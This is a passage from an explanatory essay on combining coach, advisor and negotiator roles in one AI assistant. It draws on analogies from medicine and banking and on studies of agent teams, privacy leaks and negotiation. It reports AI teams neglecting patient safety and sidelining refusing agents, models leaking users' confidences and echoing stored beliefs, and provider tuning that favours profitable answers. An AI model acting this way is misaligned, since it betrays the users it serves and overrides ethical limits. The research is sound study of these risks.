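| Providers | Average MRI referrals, 2008 | Average MRI referrals, 2010 | Change |
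|---|---|---|---|
| Began to self-refer in 2009 | 25.1 | 42.0 | +67.3% |
| Did not self-refer | 20.6 | 19.2 | −6.8% |
| Self-referred throughout | 47.0 | 45.4 | −3.4% |

CT referrals followed the same pattern, rising by 66.7% among providers who began to self-refer and falling slightly in the other two groups.

The 67% figure probably overstates the effect of the financial interest, because some of these doctors had moved to a new practice, which may have had more patients or different habits. Among those who stayed in the same practice and began to self-refer, MRI referrals rose by 21.0% and CT referrals by 14.4%. That is still a large change when referrals elsewhere were falling. But this comparison wasn't an experiment, and a doctor who expects to order more scans has more reason to buy a scanner. In 2010 self-referring providers ordered an average of 36.4 MRI scans and other providers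 14.4. Sicker patients don't seem to explain the gap, since the self-referrers' patients were slightly healthier by Medicare's measure.

GAO estimated that self-referral led to more than 400,000 additional scans in 2010, which cost Medicare about $109 million. It did not say how many were unnecessary. An unnecessary CT scan wastes money and exposes the patient to radiation that raises the risk of cancer.

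Defenders of self-referral say that it speeds up diagnosis, helps to coordinate care and saves patients a trip. People defend combined AI assistants similarly. GAO accepts that self-referral can have these benefits, but cites a finding by Medicare's advisory commission that patients had their scan on the day of an office visit less than a quarter of the time, and 8.4% of the time for brain MRI scans. Convenience was therefore a weaker justification than it sounded. GAO recommended that Medicare label self-referred scans, pay less for some of them and check that they were appropriate. The health department disagreed, and GAO still listed all three recommendations as open in February 2024.

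### Banks that lend and sell bonds

Before 1933, an American bank could lend money to a company and also underwrite its bonds, meaning sell them to investors. As a lender, the bank knew a good deal about the company's finances. If the company was in trouble, the bank could sell its bonds to customers who did not know this, and the company could use their money to repay the bank. After the crash of 1929, Congress banned the combination in the Glass-Steagall Act. The fear was that a bank would use what it learned in confidence as a lender for its own benefit as an underwriter, which is much like the fear about an AI coach.

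Kroszner and Rajan (1994), in *Is the Glass-Steagall Act Justified?*, tested whether banks had unloaded bad loans on the public. Focarelli and Pozzolo describe the method in *Conflicts of Interest in Financial Markets*. Kroszner and Rajan took industrial bonds from the first quarter of each year between 1921 and 1929, some underwritten by affiliates of commercial banks and others by investment houses, which had no such loans to unload. They then counted the defaults between 1930 and 1940. If the banks had been unloading bad loans, the bonds their affiliates underwrote should have defaulted more often.

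Among the riskier bonds, where deceiving investors would have been easiest, those from bank affiliates had lower default rates, measured by either number or total value. The bank affiliates' bonds also had better initial credit ratings. Kroszner and Rajan conclude that investors knew about the conflict and allowed for it, so banks could mostly sell only high-quality bonds.

The conflict had a cost, which the banks themselves seem to have borne. Kroszner and Rajan (1995), in *Organization Structure and Credibility*, compared banks that underwrote bonds in an internal department with banks that did so through a separate company. The internal departments handled safer-looking firms and bonds, yet got lower prices for the bonds. One would expect this if investors were more suspicious when the lenders and the sellers worked closely together. During the 1920s banks moved strongly towards separate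 companies, and regulation does not appear to explain the change.

Other historians are much more critical of the banks. *Prelude to Glass-Steagall*, an article in the Tulane Law Review, uses the congressional hearings of the 1930s to argue that large banks sold high-risk securities deceptively, citing examples from National City Bank and Chase. Focarelli and Pozzolo note that recent researchers consider the examples from those hearings strongly biased against the banks. Both accounts could be partly right, since industrial bonds can do well on average even if two large banks misled a great many customers.

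The evidence was less reassuring after banks returned to underwriting. Focarelli and Pozzolo examined defaults between 2000 and 2002 on 5,883 bonds from 1991 to 1999, about a fifth of which bank subsidiaries had underwritten. Overall, the banks' bonds were as likely to default as those of the investment houses, but their safe bonds defaulted less often and their risky ones more often. Because a bank's private knowledge matters most for risky bonds, Focarelli and Pozzolo could not rule out that banks had taken advantage of naive investors. Still, Drucker and Puri (2006), in *Banks in Capital Markets*, reviewed research from several periods and countries and found little support overall for the idea that banks exploit such conflicts. In many of the studies, a lender's involvement was a sign that the bonds were sound.

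### What carries over to software

The results differ across the three professions, and one plausible reason is that the people affected differed in how much they could see of the conflict and do about it. Investors knew that a bank was selling the bonds and could pay less for them. A patient who hears that she needs a scan can't see how many scans her doctor ordered before buying the machine, and Medicare pays much of the bill. The disputants knew from the start who might rule on their case, and the mediator had no apparent stake in which of them won. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but if this explanation is right, the employee is more like the patient than the investor, because she sees her $84,000 salary but can't see that her negotiator might have won $95,000.

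Financial incentives carry over to AI, but they act on the provider. A model doesn't benefit from a commission, and a provider can withhold fee information from it, whereas a doctor who owns a scanner knows about the financial interest. This protects the user less than it seems to, because a provider that tunes a model to raise revenue can make it favour profitable answers without giving it any fee information. One change to a popular assistant also affects all of its users on the same day, whereas GAO's figures come from thousands of doctors who each responded to their own circumstances.

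As in a bank, combining roles in an AI system lets them share information, which has benefits as well as risks. Drucker and Puri explain that a bank that has already studied a borrower can underwrite its bonds more cheaply and vouch for them with more authority, but can also use what it knows to pick out the loans it wants to get rid of. Similarly, knowledge of the lowest offer an employee would accept can be used for or against the employee.

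Reputation is a less certain protection. In one economic model that Drucker and Puri describe, a bank that sells bad bonds loses future business, but only if investors observe what it did. Bond defaults are public, whereas a weak settlement is private and the person it hurts may still leave a good review. On the other hand, a provider with ten million users has more to lose from a scandal than any single doctor. Outsiders can also test the same system in thousands of invented negotiations to see whom it favours, which nobody could do with a human negotiator.

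Licensing and personal liability carry over least, because software has no licence to lose and no money of its own. A lawyer who betrays a client can lose the right to practise, and Riedl and Desai give the example of an agent who spends $150 against a $100 limit and may have to pay the extra $50. Kolt (2025) adds in *Governing AI Agents* that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways of keeping human agents honest, may work poorly on systems that act very fast and whose decisions people can't interpret. Desai and Riedl are more optimistic. They would treat agency law as a list of harms to prevent and have engineers build the limits into the software, instead of relying on it to respond to penalties as people do.

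The lack of a personal stake also removes some temptations. The agent who overcharged for widgets wanted the $1,000, and a tired human negotiator may settle on a Friday afternoon to go home. A model has neither motive. The remaining interests are mainly the provider's, and a court can fine a provider. But someone would first have to show that the system stopped negotiating too early. The employee's own case would be weak evidence, since the offer was above her minimum and she was glad to accept it. Stronger evidence would have to come from comparing many users' negotiations, and the provider holds those records.

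## The view that one combined assistant serves people better

People who favour combined assistants object to comparing them with separate human professionals. Few employees can afford a lawyer, a financial adviser and a career coach, so for most people the alternative to one AI assistant is several separate apps or no help at all. Supporters can still accept much of the case against combining roles. Doctors who bought scanners ordered more scans, and some models turn two harmless skills into a harmful sequence.

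People who hold this view make two arguments, and either could be right even if the other is wrong. The first is that a combined assistant has only the familiar dangers of any AI system. The second is that an assistant can help more when it knows the whole situation, and that dividing the work among several systems causes failures of its own.

### The argument that nothing is new

Systems with a single role can do everything critics fear from a combined assistant: talk the employee into a bad decision, leak what she told it, or favour whoever pays its provider. A chatbot that only gives advice can be persuasive, and a negotiator can reveal a figure from its own instructions. A provider paid more for early settlements has the same incentive whether or not its system also coaches. These dangers already have familiar remedies, namely training models to keep secrets, testing them for manipulation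 and regulating commissions. A separate theory of combined roles might only distract from that work.

A single AI agent can leak private information without being combined with others. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested agents on tasks in healthcare, finance, law and business, giving them private information that the tasks did not require. Agents working alone revealed some of it in their final output in 43.2% of runs. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

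The argument also has a mathematical version, which applies when every agent is the same underlying model with different instructions and tools, as in most multi-agent systems. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) proves that a single agent can reproduce such a system. At each step, the agent takes on the instructions of whichever role should act next, reads the conversation so far and writes the next message. Because the model, instructions and history are the same, each possible message has the same probability as in the original system, and so does each whole conversation.

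The proof requires that tools return the same result for the same input, that the choice of which agent acts next depend only on the visible history and the tools' results, and that any randomness in the wording be shared. In tests on coding, mathematics, question answering, shopping and travel planning, one agent did about as well as the group. It also cost less, because it did not reprocess the shared history for each role.

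The proof that one agent with three roles behaves just like three agents assumes that every role reads the same history. Three agents that share everything already amount to a combined system as far as the $80,000 figure is concerned. The proof therefore doesn't show that merging the roles is as safe as using the negotiator the critics want, one that has never seen the coaching sessions. The proof also means that a company can't make its product more private just by calling the roles separate agents if they all read the same notes.

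The argument also relies too heavily on the kind of harm to predict the amount. The harms in the skill experiments by Xie and colleagues were ordinary, but nobody could have predicted how often they would happen by testing each skill separately. For the two Claude models, however, combining skills added no harm, as the argument would predict. Self-referral is a clearer exception to the argument because it requires two roles.

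### What a fuller picture is worth

One argument for shared context is that good advice depends on who is asking. Holding out for a $95,000 salary may be sensible for an employee with savings but reckless for one who can't risk missing a rent payment.

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, measured how much this matters. They put health and money questions without personal details to three leading models. Another model then scored the safety of each answer, first for a generic user and then for a fictional person whose profile a health or finance professional had written. When the profile described someone in very vulnerable circumstances, the score for the same answers fell from 5 out of 7 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe").

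Real conversations show a similar pattern. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) covers users in four countries of the Global South. When the scoring included a user's lasting health information, it rated conversations as high-risk 1.35 to 1.64 times as often. Conversations about fitness, lifestyle and coaching, which had looked among the safest, had 3.2 times the odds of moving into the high-risk band compared with conversations about general health information, after adjusting for the original score, country, age and gender. Conversations about emotional wellbeing had 3.5 times the odds. Someone who judges a coach's replies without knowing the user may therefore miss much of the risk.

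These results show that an assistant's ignorance of the user is dangerous, but not that an assistant with the same information would use it well. Kempermann and colleagues tested part of this by adding up to five facts about the person to each question. One version used the facts that professionals considered most relevant, and another used the facts that users said they would be most likely to mention. Neither version fully closed the gap. Defenders of combined assistants could fairly reply that an assistant learns much more than five facts in weeks of conversation. The scores also came from an AI judge, which the researchers had not checked against human experts on a large scale.

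Users' impressions are a poor guide to what memory adds. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a model about relationships every day for five days. They randomly gave each person a model with no memory, one with summaries of the person's earlier sessions, or one with a summary of a questionnaire the person had filled in. How competent, useful and close the model seemed depended more on repeated use than on whether it had information about the person. An employee who says her assistant is more helpful because it knows her may therefore just have got used to it. The experiment did not measure the quality of the advice, though, so memory may still have improved it.

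### What splitting the work costs

If the coach, the advisor and the negotiator are separate, someone has to tell each of them what the others know. The coach might condense weeks of conversation into a note, and the note might leave out that an employee would accept less pay to work from home one day a week. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) call this loss a "coordination tax" in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*.

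Kim and colleagues compared single agents with groups in 260 combinations of model, task and type of organisation, keeping the tools, instructions and computing budget the same. On financial analysis, where agents could work on different parts of a question in parallel, the best groups did 80.8% better than one agent. On planning tasks in which each step depended on the one before, every type of group did 39% to 70% worse than one agent. Looking up salaries and comparing benefits is more like the financial analysis. Bargaining, which the study did not test, is probably more like the planning tasks because each offer depends on the last reply.

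A single agent's advantage may also disappear on harder tasks. *Pay for the Fault, Not the Flow* (2026) reports that a single agent was more accurate than a group on standard test questions and cost less, but that the group did better on much more complex tasks when both had the same computing budget.

Splitting work can also leave nobody responsible for the result. People are less likely to deal with a problem when others could do so too, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for it in AI agents. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because catching 95% meant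 treating at least 27 of the 28 sick patients in the test, which alone would push the average above $1,000. The agents had to decide how many missed cases to accept in order to save money.

Either one agent wrote the whole program, or a project manager divided the work among eight programmers, who all ran on the same model and could not talk to one another. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation.

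| Model | Sepsis cases caught, team compared with one agent | Share of recommendations free of misinformation, team compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 points | −3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 points | −17 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 points | −12 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −5 points | −15 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 point | −14 points |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of these models, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A developer therefore can't assume that a more capable model will make a better team, or that a team that behaves well on one task will behave well on another.

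On the sepsis task, teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data and less likely to notice that it was missing sick patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. On the news task they accounted for only 16%, so diffusion of responsibility can't be the whole explanation. The researchers observed these behaviours but didn't control them, so it is hard to be sure that they caused the difference.

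The employee could have a similar problem if her coach, advisor and negotiator were separate systems. The coach has information that she is exhausted, the advisor has set a target of $95,000, and the negotiator has an offer of $84,000. Each could do its job properly without addressing whether she should take the offer. A single assistant could not leave that question to another system.

Other agents might ignore a separate coach's objections. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams of AI agents with single agents on an earlier set of 12 tasks, ten of which asked for business proposals with an ethical problem built in. On average, the teams scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics. When some agents in a team refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and carried on. Single agents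 refused more often, but that explained only about a fifth of the difference in ethics scores on the main model tested.

These experiments are weaker evidence for combined assistants than they first appear. All the agents in a team worked towards one goal, and no user had confided in them. Most teams also recovered to or near the single agent's level when Srinivasan and colleagues had the project manager write down the safety requirements and put one programmer in charge of safety, with authority to change anyone's work. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. It might therefore be enough to make one of three separate assistants clearly responsible for how the employee fares overall.

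The same results also support the view that combining safe systems can produce an unsafe one, because each model behaved better alone than in a team. Both sides can cite these results because they mean different things by "combining". Critics usually worry about connecting separately tested systems, while defenders have in mind one agent that does everything.

The evidence on privacy is mixed. El Yagoubi and colleagues found that splitting a task among agents reduced leaks in the final output from 43.2% of runs to 27.2%. But when they also counted internal messages and shared memory, 68.9% of runs exposed private information. This standard is strict because it counts an unnecessary message between agents as a leak. The employee would presumably care much more about whether her employer saw the $80,000 figure, and by that measure splitting helped. The internal messages would matter more to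 her if the agents belonged to different companies.

### Letting the assistant act

A combined assistant can also carry out its own advice. The most direct evidence that this might help is the bargaining experiment by Zhu and colleagues, which put 243 people into 81 groups of three. Each player had chips of several colours, which were worth different amounts to different players, and nobody knew what the chips were worth to the others. Players took turns to propose a trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. Players earned more money if they finished with more valuable chips.

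Every group played three games in random order, one with an advisor, one with a coach and one with a delegate. Players could choose on each turn whether to use the AI. The researchers scored each group on the total value its trades created, with 1 as the maximum possible. Groups with no AI had averaged 0.537.

| Role | Players who would choose it for another game | Change in group score compared with no AI | p-value (adjusted) |
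|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 44.0% | +0.006 | 0.888 (1.00) |
| Coach | 15.2% | +0.026 | 0.506 (1.00) |
| Delegate | 19.3% | +0.084 | 0.033 (0.10) |

The remaining 21.4% would choose no AI. Players liked the advisor best, often because it left them in control, but groups gained most when they had access to the delegate. That gain, 0.084, is about 16% of the score without AI. If the delegate had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. But the researchers tested three roles, which made a chance finding more likely, and adjusting for this raises the figure to 10%. The result is suggestive and worth repeating.

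Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call a "human filter". The delegate's offers went out unaltered, while players with the advisor changed 29.4% of the offers it drafted, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Players with the coach changed their offer only 30.5% of the time after its feedback, and when deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, they stuck to their first decision 96% of the time.

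The filter does not explain the results very well, though. Players used the advisor for 54.9% of their offers and the delegate for only 48.5%. Accepted offers made with the advisor's help were worth almost as much to the two traders as those from the delegate (3.20 and 3.29), and were about as numerous. The difference was larger for offers that players made without any AI, which were worth 3.11 in delegate games and 2.68 in advisor games.

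One possible reason is that the delegate's bolder offers encouraged better trades for all players. Players who made no offers through the AI in delegate games gained 21.6% more than players in the earlier games without AI. This is some evidence against the fear that a strong AI negotiator will exploit everyone else. But this result is also uncertain (p = 0.054, or 0.16 after adjustment), and Zhu and colleagues warn that good bargainers may have chosen to play for themselves when the only alternative was to hand over control. Players who ignored the advisor in advisor games gained nothing.

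Several features of the experiment make the delegate's advantage harder to interpret. The figures for groups without AI came from an earlier study, which used the same game and pay rates but different people. Players had 60 seconds for each proposal, and the AI took more than ten seconds to respond. This left players less time to read advice or revise an offer but hardly affected the delegate, which acted on its own. Players did not know when others were using AI, and they might have been more suspicious if they had known.

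The main limitation of the salary example is that no group had an AI in two roles at once. The delegate had never coached anyone and had no personal confidences to use. The experiment suggests that letting an AI act can be worth more than letting it advise, but this would also be true of a separate negotiator, so it is not evidence that the negotiator should also be the coach.

The game also gave players little good reason to overrule the AI, since the experimenters had set the value of every chip. The employee may have good reason to overrule it if she knows that her manager resents hard bargaining, or if she cares more about the relationship than about another $2,000. If she edits the negotiator's offer for either reason, her judgement would count as a mistake if only money were measured.

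### An interview after the deal

Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested a model that had closer to full context because both sides confided in it. They recruited 344 people to negotiate in pairs over a web address that a geography teacher had bought by mistake and a small business owner wanted. In half of the experiment, whatever the pair agreed was final. In the other half, a model then interviewed the buyer and seller separately for about three minutes each and drafted a new agreement, which replaced the original only if both accepted it.

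The order matters because information loses some of its bargaining value once the price is fixed. A buyer with a product launch next week would hide that deadline during the negotiation, since the seller could use it to demand more. Afterwards, the buyer can safely mention it, and the seller may want a quick sale too.

Both sides accepted the new agreement in 65 of 75 pairs, or 87%. People who had the second stage rated their satisfaction with the final deal at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for those who did not, and also thought the deal was fairer. The model did not change the price in 73 of the 75 pairs and mostly added practical terms, such as when the buyer would pay and who would handle the transfer. Only 12 of those pairs had agreed on anything beyond the price on their own.

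Older software had much less success with the same idea. Yang and Nyarko cite a study in which only 21 of 163 pairs improved a deal that could have been better for both sides. Those programs relied on preferences people had stated before negotiating, and people had to reopen the bargaining to change anything. A model that can hold a conversation and write the new terms removes both obstacles, which is a point in favour of an assistant that hears everything.

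It is less clear how much better the new agreements were. The comparison group had no second stage, so the extra satisfaction may have come partly from being asked about their interests. Participants who had the second stage knew in advance that an AI would look for "win-win improvements". They also earned a bonus for a better overall agreement, which gave them a reason to accept sensible-sounding terms. Nobody had to live with the terms afterwards, and the researchers measured satisfaction only by asking participants.

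The model also had none of the conflicts that worry critics. It earned nothing from either side, did not bargain for anyone and could not impose its proposal. The employee's assistant, by contrast, is told the minimum she will accept before the bargaining starts, acts for her alone and may belong to a company that takes a share of the deal. Lawyers disagree about whether a company that profits from its users can owe them this kind of loyalty.

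Her assistant could still use the same method. After she and her employer had agreed on $84,000, a model could ask each of them what else they wanted. It might find that she would value a day at home and that the employer needs her on a project next month. But unlike the two sides in a one-time sale of a web address, she and her employer will negotiate again next year, and it would still hurt her then if the employer had learned that she would have taken $80,000.

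### What the three views disagree about

None of these experiments randomly assigned people to one combined assistant or several separate ones, so none directly tests which serves people better. The disagreement therefore depends on several narrower factual questions.

A test could check whether what an employee tells her coach changes what her employer learns or what salary the system recommends. If combining the roles adds no new risk, the combined assistant should leak about as often as its separate parts would predict. People who think the combination itself may be unsafe expect it to leak more, while those concerned about conflicting duties would look for a lower salary recommendation even when nothing leaks.

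A good experience with the coach may lead a user to check the negotiator's offers less carefully. Defenders of a combined assistant might welcome that if the user's changes usually make the offers worse, but it would be a serious problem if the user's checking catches bad settlements.

It also matters whether a system settles sooner when its provider profits from a quick deal, or for less when it knows her minimum. If the same provider serves her employer or a rival colleague, the system could find terms that suit everyone, as the model did in the sale of the web address, or help one user at another's expense.

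Supporters and critics of combined assistants also disagree about remedies. If tests of the complete product catch failures that tests of each role miss, a provider could combine the roles and still find the dangerous cases before release. Otherwise, keeping the roles separate looks more attractive, but only if separation prevents more harm than it causes.

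## Whether what is confided in one role surfaces in another

The employee has told her coach several things that could also help her advisor and negotiator, so a system that shared nothing between roles would serve her badly. The risk is that the system passes a fact to someone who should not have it, or uses it in one of its roles for the wrong purpose.

An AI coach may also hold more sensitive facts than a human one. *Clients Prefer AI to Human Advisers When Details Are Embarrassing* (Vereckey, 2026) describes experiments in which most people preferred a human adviser to an equally competent AI, but preferred the AI when getting help meant revealing something embarrassing.

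### Which facts may reach which role

*Can LLMs keep a secret?*, by Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, summarises the theory of contextual integrity, which Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the sender, the recipient, the information itself and the "transmission principle", the terms on which the sender shares it. No fact is private or public in itself, so the minimum the employee would accept belongs in her coach's notes but not in an email to her employer.

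Here is one reasonable way to apply the theory to things she might tell the coach.

| What she told the coach | Advisor | Negotiator | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| She led a project that saved $200,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She would take less pay to work from home one day a week | Yes | Yes | Only in an offer she has approved |
| She would accept $80,000 | Yes, to judge what she can risk | Yes, as a limit but not a target | No |
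| She dreads conflict | Yes | Only if she agrees | No |
| She has been having panic attacks | Only if she raises it | No | No |

The terms on which information is shared matter as much as who receives it. She has good reason to tell the negotiator about the $80,000, so that it does not turn down $82,000, but she did not offer the figure as a target. Other people would fill in some cells differently. An AI coach that later becomes the negotiator has no settled customs about confidences to follow, as human coaches and lawyers do.

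The system can reveal a confidence to the employer by stating it, by hinting at it through its tone or the size of its concessions, or by mentioning several harmless facts from which the employer can work it out.

### Stating it outright

In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues at Meta (2025) tested whether models put the right remembered facts into messages to other people. They invented ten users with an average of 147 facts each. Eight models, given all of a user's facts, then wrote messages for tasks such as applying for a loan or negotiating a lease. To decide which facts belonged in each message, the researchers had GPT-5 answer as three kinds of people, from very private to unconcerned about privacy, and scored only the facts on which all three agreed. Another model checked each message for facts stated explicitly.

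| Model | Facts disclosed at least once where they did not belong | Necessary facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

The middle column covers about 46 tasks per user and five attempts at each, so it does not mean that a quarter of GPT-5's messages leaked. With one attempt per task, GPT-5 had improperly disclosed 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. Small risks add up over repeated messages. If each message has an independent chance p of including a particular fact, the chance that at least one of n messages includes it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A 2% chance per message becomes 55% over 40 messages. An assistant that writes to the employee's manager every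 week would send that many within a year.

Some disclosures were bizarre, such as a message about lease terms that told the landlord the user's nursing licence had been suspended. But models often chose the right subject and gave too much detail. When GPT-5 wrote to a financial aid office, it included 81.7% of the necessary financial facts and 14.3% of the unnecessary ones. This is a bad sign for the salary example, because the employee's minimum is a detail about the subject under negotiation. A long coaching history may increase the risk, since GPT-5's violations rose steadily as the researchers added more facts that it should have withheld.

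*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a different flow of information, from memory into an answer to the user herself. It gave 18 models lists of remembered facts, averaging about ten per list, followed by a question from the user. In 200 cases, some of the facts came from another part of the user's life and had no bearing on the question. A model failed a case if such a fact clearly distorted at least one of its three answers. The median failure rate was 53%.

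The researchers searched for cases where models were likely to fail, so that figure does not mean that half of ordinary answers go wrong. Nothing reached a third party, either. The closest parallel is information passing from the coach role to the advisor role, as when the employee asks what her job pays elsewhere and the system names a lower amount because it remembers that she dreads conflict.

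Another 100 cases tested whether models used a remembered fact when it was relevant. Without these cases, a model that ignored its memory would have had a perfect record of not revealing facts in the wrong context.

| Model | An irrelevant memory distorted the answer | The model failed to make full use of relevant memories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0% | 2% |
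| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 4% |
| Grok 4 | 86.0% | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 91.0% | 12% |

GPT-4o leaked little, but that looks less impressive given its 53% rate of failing to use information it should have used. Claude Opus 4.5 did fairly well on both measures, so discretion does not have to make a model less useful.

The remaining 200 cases tested whether models agreed with a belief stored in the user's memory when the question called for an objective answer. The median failure rate in these cases was 97.8%. If the coach has noted that the employee thinks she is not worth more than $85,000, an advisor that reads the note may well agree with her.

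Newer models were not consistently better. GPT-5.2 beat GPT-4o on both measures in the table, but Llama 4 Maverick let irrelevant memories into 59.0% of cases, compared with 17.5% for the older Llama 3.3 70B. In *CIMemories*, GPT-5 disclosed more than GPT-4o but also included more of what the message needed. Neither paper covers the leading models of late 2026, which could be much better or worse.

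### Hinting at it

A negotiator can reveal an employee's minimum through its offers even if it never states it. Suppose her minimum is $80,000, and the negotiator starts at $110,000 and plans to come down to her minimum in ten equal steps. Each step is $3,000, so an employer who knows there will be ten equal steps can calculate her minimum after the first one.

Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, simulated 3,000 negotiations in which a buyer's offers rose towards a secret budget by a similar rule. Three prediction programs estimated the budget from features such as the offers, their timing and the final price. Their estimates missed by at most 5% of the range of possible budgets in 82% to 83% of cases, compared with about 10% for guessing the average every time. The simulation used no language model, and the rule always led to the budget if the bargaining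 went on long enough. The result therefore shows how much a predictable negotiator reveals, and current models may be less predictable.

Rani then added random variation to the offers, which cut the programs' accuracy to between 33% and 40%, though they had been trained only on offers without it. With the variation, the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 97.0% to 90.4%, and reaching agreement took 1.43 times as long. The final price rose from 89.0% to 90.8% of the buyer's budget, which Rani scores as a slight improvement even though the buyer pays more.

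Some evidence suggests that language models give similar signals. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining over supply contracts, the quantities that buyers first proposed reflected their private circumstances, and the signal persisted into the final contract. Some counterparties will look for such signals. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a bargaining benchmark, agents are instructed to infer the other side's limit from its offers, timing and messages.

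Wording and style can also reveal what a user has confided. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) studied routine messages that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for one invented user. A program trained on that model's writing could predict better than chance which facts the model had in memory, sometimes even when the message never mentioned them. A judge that checked the text for explicit disclosures did much worse, so benchmarks that rely on such judges probably understate leakage. In a separate test with secret numbers, more capable models tended to leak more.

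Telling the model to keep a secret does not fully prevent leaks. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) found that stricter instructions to a small open model weakened the traces of a secret in unrelated outputs but did not remove them. Fairoze and colleagues found that more emphatic instructions could make such traces stronger. An ordinary employer is unlikely to analyse messages closely enough to find these traces, but a large company that bargains with thousands of people through the same model would have more reason to try.

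It is easier to keep the offers from hinting at the employee's minimum. The negotiator could base them on market pay and consult her minimum only before rejecting a final offer. Her employer would then learn little from the negotiator's concessions, although accepting $82,000 would still show that her minimum was no higher.

### Putting harmless facts together

Suppose the employee tells the coach in March that her partner has lost his job, in April that her rent goes up in June, and in May that she has stopped applying elsewhere. She has not told the coach her minimum, but anyone who knows all three facts can guess that she will not walk away. A filter that looks for the figure $80,000 would let all three through.

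Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, built a benchmark called MemJoin to measure this. Each of its 288 invented cases spreads a sensitive fact over several conversations. In the paper's opening example, a user mentions the date of an appointment in one conversation and a booking code in another. A directory in a third shows that the code stands for counselling at a particular clinic. The user later asks for something ordinary, such as a packing list, which the model can provide without mentioning counselling.

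Six memory systems stored the conversations and passed up to five records to a model, Qwen3.5-9B, which was instructed not to volunteer private facts the task did not need. In 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system, the model still stated the complete sensitive fact in at least two of its three answers. The rate was 22.9% when the model received the full original conversations and zero when it received no history. An answer counted only if it gave the service, the place and the date and linked them to the right person, though an employer could do damage with much less information.

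Disclosure depended on the links between records as well as the details in them. In cases where the service, place and date all remained visible, replacing the names and identifiers that the records shared reduced disclosure from 16.4% to 7.7% with one memory system and from 15.0% to 1.9% with another. This resembles Spera's rules with several preconditions.

The experiment covered seven open models with 3 to 31 billion parameters, all much smaller than the models behind the leading assistants. Qwen3.5-9B completed only 14% to 20% of the tasks when it used retrieved memories. A stronger model might be better at recognising what to leave out, but also at combining the clues. The results show no clear trend. The larger of two Gemma models disclosed less than the smaller one, while the largest Qwen model disclosed more with its reasoning mode on than off.

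### Training one model for several roles

A provider can also weaken a model's discretion by accident. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned (further trained) six models on a few thousand examples that contained no privacy violations.

The main experiment used 3,000 requests to an office assistant, each with two equally useful answers. In one answer, the assistant asked before using information from elsewhere, such as the user's emails, while in the other it decided what was relevant and used it without asking. The researchers trained copies of each model on one kind of answer or the other, then tested the copies on 493 unrelated scenarios about what an agent should share.

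The models that learned to ask first lost less than 1.5% of their accuracy, while those that learned to go ahead without asking lost 70.2% on average. The worst affected fell from about 90% to between 6% and 12%. On *CIMemories* the average loss was 15%. The models seem to have learned that they were free to use any information they could see. Being more helpful was not the problem, since both kinds of answer solved the user's task.

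Real training data had a smaller but similar effect.

| Training data | Loss of accuracy, GPT-4o mini | Loss of accuracy, GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathetic conversations | 24.3% | 20.4% |
| Customer support | 17.1% | 18.9% |

These losses are relative, so a 24.3% loss would take a model from being right 90% of the time to about 68%. Training on school mathematics problems had almost no effect. Scores on standard tests of safety and common sense hardly fell after training on either kind of conversation, so a company relying on those tests would not notice the damage.

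In the most harmful training examples, which looked a lot like coaching, people described their feelings and experiences over several turns while the assistant affirmed or mirrored what they said. Detached, businesslike exchanges had the opposite effect on the model.

If this holds for current models, training a single model to be a warm coach could make it a less discreet negotiator. Separating the two roles' memories would not solve the problem, because the negotiator would still need some confidential facts to do its job. A provider could train a separate model for each role, or use one model and define the roles only through instructions. Goel and colleagues found no significant loss of privacy when they included up to 256 examples of proactive help in the prompt instead of training on them.

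Better training data also helps somewhat. Removing the most harmful tenth of the empathetic conversations reduced GPT-4o mini's loss from 24.3% to 14.9%. Replacing half of the "go ahead" answers with "ask first" answers reduced its loss in the main experiment from 98.1% to 65%, which is still severe.

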